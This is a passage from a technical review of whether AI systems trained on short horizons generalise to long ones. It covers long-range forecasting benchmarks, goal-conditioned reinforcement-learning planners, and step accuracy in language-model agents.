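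Such curves are harder to interpret when the questions differ. In an analysis of two forecasting sites, the pseudonymous writer niplav found that forecasts on the same question improved as its resolution approached, yet questions with longer ranges had slightly better scores than questions with shorter ones. People may ask easier questions about the distant future. A single question can also become easier to score well on as its range lengthens. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each month, a forecaster who knows that rate has an expected score of 0.09 at one month, 0.25 at seven months and 0.07 at 24 months. The score is better at 24 months because the event has very likely happened by then.

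Researchers can test long-range forecasts without waiting years by asking about a simulated world. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), models forecast quantities such as the size of a state's treasury or the number of its cities. Their average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to a peak of 0.287, then fell to 0.264 at 210 turns. At that longest range, the average model would have done better by always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. This suggests overconfidence.

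As with the weather models ACE2 and GraphCast, the better short-range forecaster may be worse at long range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares 28 models' forecasts in the same simulated world with their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. More capable models gave better forecasts at 30 turns (rank correlation 0.67) but worse ones at 210 turns (−0.42). The confidence interval for the second correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the reversal could be slight.

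Evidence that the simulated world resembles the real one is also modest. Models' rankings in *ForecastBench-Sim* had a correlation of 0.43 with their rankings on ForecastBench's real dataset questions. Most of the resolved real questions are short-range, so the correlation provides little evidence about whether the simulation is a good guide to forecasts several years ahead.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

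If a language model's training data stop in early 2024, developers can ask it to predict events from later that year and score its answers immediately, because the outcomes are already known. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes how Turtel and colleagues (2025) used this approach to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved events from Polymarket, a prediction market. They rewarded low Brier scores, and accuracy rose substantially. The model worked from information the researchers had already collected, so the training did not teach it what to look up.

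Prediction markets offer a limited number of questions, most of them with yes-or-no answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Filtering left about 52,000 questions, which resolved between January 2024 and April 2025. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

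The Brier score was a poor reward by itself. In the version for open-ended questions, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right, given with confidence $p$, earns $p^2$ on average, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025, hardly more than the zero for not guessing. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. When the researchers added a point for each correct answer, the share fell to about 4%. This problem would probably be worse at long lead times, where even the best guess is often unlikely to be right.

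Chandak and colleagues tested the finished model on 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025, drawn from different newspapers. Its Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times as large. In both training and testing, however, the model had access to news articles published up to one month before the resolution date. The test questions came from a later period than the training questions, but the model did not have to forecast further ahead. The result therefore shows that the skill carries over to new events, but does not test whether it carries over to longer horizons.

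Results for stock prices are less encouraging. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compares two models trained for the task with a general-purpose model, GLM-5.3. Higher scores are better:

| | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

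The larger trained model beats GLM-5.3 by 7.5 points on short horizons and trails it by 5.1 on long ones. Training may have taught skills that mainly help with short-range forecasts, or GLM-5.3 may have knowledge that matters more over longer periods. None of these studies appears to have scored a model's forecasts against outcomes at longer lead times than those it was trained on.

Live training would still require waiting for outcomes. In *FutureWorld*, agents search for information about events that have not happened yet and receive a reward once the outcome is known. This prevents them from looking up the answer, but it also means that most of the early training signal comes from questions that resolve within days.

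### Human forecasts of five to twenty-five years

Muehlhauser tried to avoid the wait by checking old forecasts, but he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise but hard to check. Checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, for example, took some guesswork because the available sources gave figures for some years but not for 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to show whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

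A better record exists because the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political specialists for numerical forecasts in 1988 and 1997. They gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they did the same for changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report the average Brier scores across all three lead times. The third column shows what a forecaster would have scored by giving the overall base rate every time:

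| | Brier score | Base rate's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

Beating the base rate is hard because nobody in 1997 knew how often these events would happen by 2022. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Errors grew with lead time on both topics, about 2.5 times faster for borders. Part of that growth is unavoidable, because more countries change over 25 years than over five, which makes the outcomes less one-sided and so harder to predict.

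*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, uses a measure that depends less on how common the events are. This measure is the probability that a forecaster rated an event that happened as more likely than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. In 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and other forecasters 0.89. Even five-year forecasts about borders scored only 0.86.

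These figures are remarkable for a quarter of a century, but the researchers chose slow-moving questions so that forecasters would have some chance of success. Only three countries in the nuclear set changed status, and the samples were small, with 13 people making forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues regard the results as a proof of concept. Chaos limits prediction of the exact path of events, but borders and weapons programmes may change slowly enough that present conditions still help to predict them.

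When applied to each person's five-year probability, the compounding formula predicted their 10-year and 25-year forecasts to within 8 percentage points on average, better than adding the risks up. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than the formula implies. They may have adjusted too little, or they may have believed the risk would fall.

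Muehlhauser cites an unpublished report on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run. According to the report, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance about 375 days before questions closed, while superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. In a later tournament, held in 2022, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Language models have no comparable record beyond a year or two, so nobody can yet compare them with people at 10 or 25 years.

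### Substitutes for waiting

One substitute for waiting to see whether long-range forecasts come true is to check whether they are consistent with one another. If a model gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2027 and a 20% chance of happening by 2028, at least one of these forecasts must be wrong. Some checks measure how much profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting such contradictions. If a model gives a 60% chance both to an event happening and to it not happening, a bettor trading at those odds could sell two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, for a profit of 20 cents.

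Chandak and colleagues applied consistency checks developed by Paleka and colleagues to questions reaching as far as 2028. Chandak and colleagues' training improved consistency by 44% on the betting measure and 19% on a statistical one. Paleka and colleagues had found that consistency correlates strongly with accuracy, but they could show this only for questions with known outcomes. Consistent forecasts can also be badly wrong. For example, the forecaster who turned 10% a month into 92% over two years followed the rules of probability but was still mistaken about the minister.

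Asking a model about past events while withholding later information tests its forecasts against real outcomes, but later information is hard to exclude. Search engines may return articles updated after the event, and questions written from news reports can give away the answer. Before Chandak and colleagues corrected the questions they had selected, more than 40% contained the answer outright. A model trained on uncorrected questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

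Such leaks can decide a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent evaluations, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers estimated that 1.65% of its search results revealed later information. The reviewers concluded that such tests had not ruled out leakage or chance as explanations for the apparent parity.

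For long lead times, the language model itself is a larger obstacle. A weather model works only from the atmospheric state it is given, so researchers can start it from any date outside its training data. A language model has been trained on years of text that may mention the outcome. To test it fairly on a ten-year forecast made in 2016, developers would have to train it only on text from before that forecast. With a current model, they can test forecasts only over the period since its training data ended. Chandak and colleagues, who treated April 2025 as the cutoff, had four months.

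Developers can also score a model against other forecasters before the outcome is known. On unresolved market questions, Karger and colleagues score a model by the squared difference between its forecast and the crowd's forecast from the previous day. This gives the model some credit for anticipating how opinion will move, since crowds tend to become more accurate as an event approaches, but none for being right when the crowd is wrong.

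Copying the market price is also an attractive way to forecast. When Bastani and colleagues gave models the market price, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The Copier Line*, published under the pseudonym Dominus (2026), examined 527 ForecastBench entrants using only resolved market questions. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. At short lead times, the market price is at least a demanding standard. On a question ten years away, a model that matches the crowd's forecast exactly also shares its errors, which nobody can measure until the question resolves.

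## Planners that join short routes into long ones

A person who knows every ten-minute walk in a city can cross it by joining such walks together, even if they have never made the full trip. Several research groups have tried to build agents that join short routes in this way. In their work, the horizon is the distance from the agent's starting point to its goal, usually counted in steps.

### Goal-reaching agents

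A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, chooses an action $a$ based on the current state $s$ and a goal $g$. The goal is another state of the same environment, such as a place in a maze or an arrangement of blocks on a table, and the agent should reach it in as few steps as possible.

Developers can make training examples for such a policy from almost any recording. In a method called hindsight relabelling, they pick a state the agent reached later in a run and treat it as if it had been the goal. A 1,000-step recording of a robot wandering through a maze then contains examples of reaching goals 1, 10 or 500 steps away. Researchers can train on the nearby goals alone and test on the distant ones, so this is an unusually clean setting for measuring horizon generalisation.

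Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Their analysis uses a distance $d(s,g)$. In the simplest case, this is the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$. It can differ between the two directions, as in a city with one-way streets, but it obeys the triangle inequality

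$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g).$$

The shortest route through a waypoint $w$ can't be shorter than the shortest route overall. The two have the same length if $w$ lies on a shortest route.

Planning invariance is the property of choosing the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way to it, or

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi(a\mid s,w).$$

A planning-invariant agent gains nothing from a separate planner that gives it one waypoint at a time, because it already acts as if it had that planner.

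### The proof by doubling

Myers and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses its actions by such a distance and acts optimally for all goals within some fixed radius, it acts optimally for every goal.

Suppose the agent always takes a shortest route to goals up to 10 steps away, and a researcher gives it a goal 20 steps away. Some shortest route to that goal passes through a waypoint 10 steps from the start. Because the agent is planning-invariant, its first action towards the goal is the one it would take towards the waypoint. That action begins a shortest route to the waypoint, so it also begins a shortest route to the goal. The agent is now 19 steps from the goal, and the same argument applies to its next action. It therefore reaches every goal up to 20 steps away by a shortest route.

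By the same reasoning, an agent that can reach goals up to 20 steps away can reach goals up to 40 steps away, then 80, and so on. After $n$ doublings it can reach goals $10\times2^n$ steps away, which is 10,240 steps after ten doublings.

The argument depends on the agent having mastered nearby goals everywhere. If it can't find its way over even 10 steps in one district, the proof fails for every route through that district. The theorem covers new pairs of start and goal, but Myers and colleagues exclude states the agent has never seen. Ngo's objection therefore still applies, since a company's path over five years may include a recession that appeared in none of the one-month practice runs.

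A learned distance can also obey the triangle inequality and still be useless for long routes. For example, a distance that is correct up to 10 steps and equals 10 for everything farther away satisfies the inequality, because the inequality limits only how large a long distance can be. But an agent more than 10 steps from its goal couldn't use this distance to tell whether it was walking towards the goal or away from it. The proof needs the distance to identify waypoints that lie on actual shortest routes.

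Planning invariance is not enough by itself either. An agent that acts at random is planning-invariant, because it does the same thing whatever its goal, but it fails at both near and far goals.

### How much success survives each doubling

Real agents make mistakes, so Myers and colleagues define a parameter $\eta$, the share of its success rate that an agent keeps each time the distance doubles. If the agent always succeeds within some starting radius, its success rate after $n$ doublings is $\eta^n$. After four doublings, at 16 times the starting radius, about 6% of attempts succeed if $\eta=0.5$ and about 41% if $\eta=0.8$.

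They also define an agent's reach, which adds up its success rate over all distances, in units of the starting radius. The first unit contributes 1. The next band runs from 1 to 2, the one after it from 2 to 4, then from 4 to 8. In the worst case, the success rate throughout a band is as low as at its far edge, which gives

$$\text{Reach}=1+\eta(2-1)+\eta^2(4-2)+\eta^3(8-4)+\dots=1+\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\quad\text{if }\eta<\tfrac12.$$

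Each band is twice as wide as the one before but has $\eta$ times the success rate, so its contribution is $2\eta$ times as large. When $\eta$ is below 0.5, the contributions shrink and the total is finite (1.125 for $\eta=0.1$ and 3 for $\eta=0.4$). At 0.5, every band adds another 0.5, so the sum grows without limit. Above 0.5, each band adds more than the last.

An agent with unbounded reach can still lose most of its success as the horizon grows. Going from 100 days to 10,000, as in Christiano's example, takes a little under seven doublings. An agent with $\eta=0.5$ would keep 1% of its success over that range, and one with $\eta=0.8$ would keep 23%.

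There is also little reason to expect $\eta$ to stay constant. Suppose an agent reaches a nearby goal 90% of the time, and each doubling of the distance doubles the number of such stretches it must complete, with each stretch succeeding or failing independently. Its success rate is then 81% after one doubling, 66% after two, 43% after three and 19% after four. The share of its success rate that it keeps falls from 0.9 at the first doubling to 0.43 at the fourth, although each stretch is as easy as before.

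### From a grid to a simulated ant

Myers and colleagues began with a navigation task small enough to store a separate number for every pair of states. They collected short runs, recorded the average number of steps from each state to every other, and had an agent move so as to minimise this number. They then corrected the table using the triangle inequality. Wherever a route through a waypoint was shorter than the recorded distance, they recorded the shorter distance instead, and they repeated this until nothing changed. An agent using the corrected table reached distant goals nearly as often as near ones, and giving it waypoints did not help further. This success is unsurprising, because the procedure is close to a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths on a map.

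Neural networks have to estimate distances for pairs they have not seen. The researchers trained several with contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), in which a network learns to tell which later states followed a given state and action. A plain network, free to output any number as a distance, generalised worse than networks that measured the straight-line distance between their internal representations of state and goal, which had an $\eta$ of about 0.5. The best method, CMD-1, whose architecture forces its distances to obey the triangle inequality, had an $\eta$ of about 0.8. The trained methods that gained least from waypoints also tended to keep most of their success at longer distances. No trained method succeeded every time, even on the easiest goals, so the theorem's starting condition did not quite hold.

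The harder test used a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight motor controls. The researchers trained it only on goals within 10 metres and tested it on goals up to 30 metres away. They compared CMD-1, CRL with three different training losses, and soft actor-critic, which learns by temporal differences. Both the training method and the architecture affected how distant a goal the ant could reach. Some agents reached goals beyond the training range, but no method generalised perfectly.

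They also measured $\eta$ for an ant in a maze with a winding S-shaped corridor and for a simulated humanoid, again after training within 10 metres:

| | 5 to 10 m | 15 to 30 m | 25 to 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in maze, CMD | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Ant in maze, CRL | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid, CMD | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Humanoid, CRL | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The first column lies within the training range, so it does not measure horizon generalisation. In the second, the triangle inequality made a very large difference in the maze and a small one for the humanoid. In the third, even the better architecture fell well below 0.5. The measured $\eta$ therefore falls with distance, so the formula for unbounded reach, which assumes a constant $\eta$, does not apply to these agents.

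### Joining recordings by temporal-difference learning

In temporal-difference learning, a model learns from its own later estimates. Suppose one recording goes from home to the station in 10 steps and another from the station to the airport in 30. No recording goes from home to the airport. The model first learns from the second recording that the station is 30 steps from the airport. It then applies the rule

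$$D(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D(s',g),$$

where $D$ is the estimated distance and $s'$ is the state one step later. The state just before the station gets an estimate of 31, the one before that gets 32, and home eventually gets 40. Researchers call this stitching. Myers and colleagues expect it to produce planning invariance when the model can store a separate estimate for every pair of states and learning has fully converged.

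A neural network never converges that exactly. Each estimate is fitted to another estimate, so it contains that estimate's error plus its own. If each one-step link underestimates the distance by 0.05 steps, a goal 4,000 steps away looks 200 steps too close. When errors of that size vary from place to place, they can easily hide the difference of a step or two between a good action and a bad one.

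Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this build-up in a task resembling a combination lock. The states form a line, and each has one correct action out of two. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start, so the agent has to memorise the whole sequence. They compared ordinary one-step learning with a version that adds up the real rewards over $n=64$ steps before it relies on an estimate:

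$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^{n}V(x_{t+n}).$$

For a lock with 4,096 states, this shortens the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64.

As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the other learner's. Both fitted their immediate targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's estimates were much farther from the true values, and their error grew with distance from the end of the lock. A developer who monitored only the fit to the next estimate would have missed the problem. Similarly, a weather model can score well on one-step forecasts and still have a fault that ruins a long rollout. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

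### Shortening the horizon

Park and colleagues then tried four standard methods on four difficult tasks with simulated robots, such as rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, for instance by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images. None of the methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Enlarging the networks to up to 591 million parameters, 35 times their original size, did not fix this.

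Two changes helped, on different tasks. Adding up real rewards over several steps, as with the lock, shortened the chain of value estimates. Splitting the policy into an upper level that proposes a waypoint and a lower level that chooses actions to reach it shortened the distance each level had to handle. With eight cubes, agents without this split never scored above zero. Park and colleagues compare the split to how language models do better when they work through a problem in stages. Their method, SHARSA, makes both changes and was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them.

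The researchers acknowledge that using two levels reduces the build-up of error but doesn't remove it. Chunks of 64 steps make the chain 64 times shorter, so a task 64 times longer needs a chain as long as the original. Adding up real rewards over long chunks also assumes that the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal within each chunk.

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, instead made the doubling argument into a training rule. They value a goal $d$ steps away at $\gamma^d$, so the triangle inequality becomes

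$$V(s,g)\ge V(s,w)\,V(w,g),$$

and they train the value of a long route towards the product of the values of its two parts. If the waypoints fall near the middle, a goal 1,000 steps away takes about 10 rounds of joining, compared with 1,000 links for one-step learning and 16 for 64-step chunks. On simulated robot tasks longer than 1,000 steps, the method did better than earlier ones.

An agent that searches all possible waypoints for the best one will tend to pick a waypoint whose value the network has overestimated. *Transitive RL* therefore takes its waypoints from the recorded run that contains both the start and the goal. This limits how far the method can extend the horizon, because a goal that never appears after the start in any recording gets no training target.

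The joining rule also assumes that the same action always has the same result. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) show in *GTRL* how this assumption can fail, using a teleporter that sends the agent to place A or place B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A but 10 steps from B. The joining rule finds a recording that went through A and treats that outcome as something the agent can choose, so it values the goal as if it were always 2 steps away. The correct discounted value corresponds to 6.4 steps. More data does not help, because the error comes from chaining the luckiest recorded transitions.

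Chowdhury and colleagues fix this by adding back one-step temporal-difference learning, which averages over the outcomes of an action and needs no waypoint. It handles random outcomes and pairs that no recording connects, while the joining rule still covers most of the distance. Across 19 simulated tasks, the combination had the highest average success rate of the methods they compared.

Training only on short segments always loses some information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives small examples. In one, an agent makes 11 choices and earns a point for each greedy one, but even one greedy choice brings a large penalty, say 100 points, after the last choice. Training that counts only the rewards from those 11 steps will favour being greedy every time, which appears to earn 11 points but actually earns −89, while never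 being greedy would earn 0. In another example, an early choice determines the final outcome but leaves no trace in any of the training segments, so no number of segments would show which choice was better.

These examples show that joining short segments fails when a consequence is both delayed and invisible in the meantime, as when a business decision slowly damages customers' trust without showing up in the monthly accounts. If the state showed that the agent had been greedy, and some segments included the penalty, temporal-difference learning could propagate the penalty back to the first choice.

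### When practice on distant goals does harm

Distant goals are harder to learn than nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, report that training on distant goals can also make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. Ordinary tests can't show this, because an agent that fails at a distant goal may have failed only because the task was long. The researchers therefore gave each trained policy a perfect planner, which supplied the best waypoint at a fixed, short distance, so that the policy never had to aim at anything far away.

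Even so, policies that had learned by imitating recorded actions did much worse if their relabelled training goals had been more distant. The effect depended on how training worked:

- Policies trained by reinforcement learning suffered a milder version, and how mild depended on the training objective and the type of policy.
- When the researchers sampled goals so that nearby ones were common and distant ones rare, policies could keep performing well despite having seen some distant goals.
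- When they mixed in random states unrelated to the run as goals, all the methods got worse.

Their explanation is that a distant goal often carries little information about what to do now. Suppose a robot has to move three cubes, and the recordings contain every order equally often. The final arrangement is the same in every case, so it gives no clue to which cube the robot moved first. The state a few seconds later shows it, which is worth $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ bits. In general, for a later time $k'>k$,

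$$I(A_t;S_{t+k'}\mid S_t)\le I(A_t;S_{t+k}\mid S_t),$$

where $I$ is the information that a future state gives about the present action $A_t$, beyond what the present state $S_t$ already gives. When goals say little, a network that learns by imitation can reduce its training error almost as well by ignoring them. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly the policies' actions responded to small changes in the goal and in the current state. After training on distant goals, the policies relied less on the goal at every distance, including short ones.

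In reinforcement learning, the estimated values also indicate which actions lead towards the goal. This signal too weakens with distance from the goal. With $\gamma=0.99$, wasting one step lowers the value by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away and by about 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away.

The inequality assumes that the recorded agent acted on the current state alone. Someone carrying out a five-year plan also acts on the plan, so the outcome may reveal more about their early decisions than the inequality implies. The experiments used simulated robots, and the results were clearest in tasks where an arm moves cubes. Nobody has shown the same effect in records of human plans.

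To fix this, Zhou and colleagues trained one policy only on nearby goals and used it as a teacher. A second policy is given the distant goal and learns to act as the teacher would if given a waypoint along the route. This technique, which predates their work, amounts to training planning invariance directly. They extended it by also training the second policy to match how the teacher's actions change when the current state changes slightly. Success rose from 40% to 57% with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three, but only from 0% to 3% with four.

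Part of the problem was distraction. When the task was to move just one cube while two others lay nearby, success rose from 18% to 74%. The finding implies that a developer following Christiano's schedule of growing horizons should include nearby goals at every stage, because the later stages may otherwise weaken the skill learned in the earlier ones.

### Searching inside a learned predictor

The agents above choose each action directly. Another kind of planner uses a world model, a learned simulator of the kind described earlier. It converts a camera image and a picture of the goal into latent states, which are compact lists of numbers. It then generates many sequences of actions, runs the model forward for each, and chooses the sequence whose last latent state is closest to the goal's.

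A world model with a low one-step error can still give bad plans. Errors compound over the rollout, but Li and colleagues point to a second cause. The planner measures straight-line distance between latent states, and one-step training does not make that distance match the number of steps between them. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall may look almost identical and have very similar latent states, even though the route between them is long. A planner that relies on straight-line distance will steer into the wall, no matter how well the model predicts each step.

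Li and colleagues' method, RC-aux, addresses both causes. It replaces one-step training with training on rollouts several steps long, and adds a small network that estimates whether the agent can get from one state to another within $h$ steps. If a recorded run took 12 steps between two states, the network should output no for $h = 8$ and yes for $h = 15$. It therefore has to learn how many steps apart the states are, and can't succeed by only recognising that they came from the same run. During planning, the agent can use these estimates to favour sequences from which the goal still looks reachable in the remaining steps.

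They compared RC-aux with the original world model, which they had given extra training so that the comparison would be fair. These are the success rates on five tasks:

| Task | Original model, trained further | RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| TwoRoom | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| Push-T | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The gain is largest on Wall, where obstacles make straight-line distance most misleading. On Reacher and Cube, results varied by about 5 to 8 percentage points between groups of test episodes, so the small gains there could be noise. RC-aux did not set a record on Wall, where DINO-WM, a model whose image encoder had learned from a large outside collection of pictures, scored 96%. However, DINO-WM needs far more computation to plan.

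On Wall, the researchers also tested the two training changes separately, with the planner using only straight-line distance. Training on longer rollouts alone raised success from 52.8% to 69.6%, adding the reachability estimates alone raised it to 60.0%, and combining them raised it to 74.8%. When they kept the longer rollouts but replaced the yes-or-no question about reachability within a step budget with a direct estimate of the number of steps, success was only 63.6%.

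The labels come from recorded runs, so if no recording took the shortest way between two states, the network will underestimate what the agent can reach. The method also trains the model on rollouts and budgets chosen to match those used in planning, which brings the training horizon closer to the planning horizon. How well such a planner would do over much longer horizons remains open, and Li and colleagues list this as future work.

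## Language-model agents: from short tasks to long ones

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a computer command, and reads the result before it acts again. It usually starts with most of the skills that each step of a long task requires, unlike the simulated ant, which had to learn to walk. A developer might therefore hope that making each step more reliable will be enough for the agent to complete long tasks. Researchers measure these agents' horizons in steps, or by how long the task would take a person.

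### Step accuracy and the length of a task

Step accuracy, $p$, is the probability that an agent carries out one step correctly. Suppose that $p$ is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent of each other, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives $H\ln p=\ln s$, so

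$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

This is roughly how many steps an agent can complete at three success rates:

| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible task about ten times longer. For high accuracies, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so halving the error rate about doubles the horizon. The same improvement extends the horizon much less in a rollout that amplifies its errors.

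Real agents can do better than the formula predicts if they repair their mistakes. An agent with 99% step accuracy that notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes in time does as well as one with 99.9% step accuracy that fixes none. Agents can also do worse than the formula predicts if their accuracy falls as the task goes on.

### A running total

To find out whether step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They give a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they supply one word, and the model looks up that word's number and adds it to a running total. If "table" is 14 and "river" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 14 to −16.

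They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with constant step accuracy would fail that early only if it got about one step in 22 wrong, which is inconsistent with a nearly perfect first step. The larger models lasted for many more turns than the smaller ones, although nearly all of them did about equally well on the first step.

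Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs lengthened. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so a mistake wasn't counted again on later turns.

Models may become less accurate because they handle long texts less well than short ones, or because reading their own earlier mistakes leads them to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so the length of the text mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They think it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of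 wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Increasing model size fixed only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated household chores and online shopping.

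### The effect of reasoning first

Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the models' reasoning from earlier turns is deleted from the text, so they work out each new turn more or less from scratch. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that don't reason first, which supports this explanation. Telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

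Deleting the history is easy in this task because the model needs only the latest total. If an agent running a shop had its history deleted, it would also lose information it needed, such as its own policies.

Reasoning also lets a model do more in a single turn. In another test, the researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest models whose weights anyone can download, managed at most six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of 99.99%.

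All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts don't show how current models rank. The researchers note that a model could in theory add up a list in parallel instead of one word at a time. They regard success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world, since a real agent also has to choose among many possible actions.

The running total measures the length of the tasks a trained model can carry out. Researchers have to control the length of the training tasks to learn whether training on short tasks produces that ability.

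### Changing only the number of steps

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so comparing them with short tasks can mislead. Kim, Cho and colleagues (*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, 2026) constructed tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning at every length, and differed only in the number of actions needed to finish.

Length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. The researchers attribute this to credit assignment and the difficulty of finding successful behaviour. Success quickly becomes rarer as runs get longer. If an agent early in training gets 80% of its steps right, and only a perfect run earns a reward, it succeeds in 33% of 5-step runs, 1.2% of 20-step runs and about one in 70,000 50-step runs. It therefore learns nothing from most of its long runs.

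*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) attributes the instability to noise in the training updates. Many current methods compare the result of a whole run with the average result, rather than estimating the value of each intermediate state. But an agent's chance of success can change sharply during a run. After a failed web search, for example, the agent is much less likely to find the right answer, and a method that ignores this will penalize sensible later actions for the earlier failure.

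Kim and colleagues made training more stable by shortening the horizon. They either let agents use larger actions that combine several steps or split the goal into subgoals. According to *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, both methods improved results on Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way. Agents trained with the shortened horizon also did better on longer versions that they had not practised.

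The step-accuracy formula suggests one reason. An agent that makes 40 separate decisions, each with 98% accuracy, completes the task 45% of the time. If it bundles every four steps into one decision with the same accuracy, it makes ten decisions and completes the task 82% of the time. Assuming the same accuracy is optimistic, because a bundle of four steps may be harder to get right than a single step.

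Park and colleagues' robots benefited from a similar change, and Christiano's shopkeeper, who plans by the week instead of by the customer, does much the same. In a puzzle, a developer can easily see which steps belong together, but an agent that runs a company would have to find useful groups of steps for itself, and some of them might stop working when conditions changed.

### Chains of school problems

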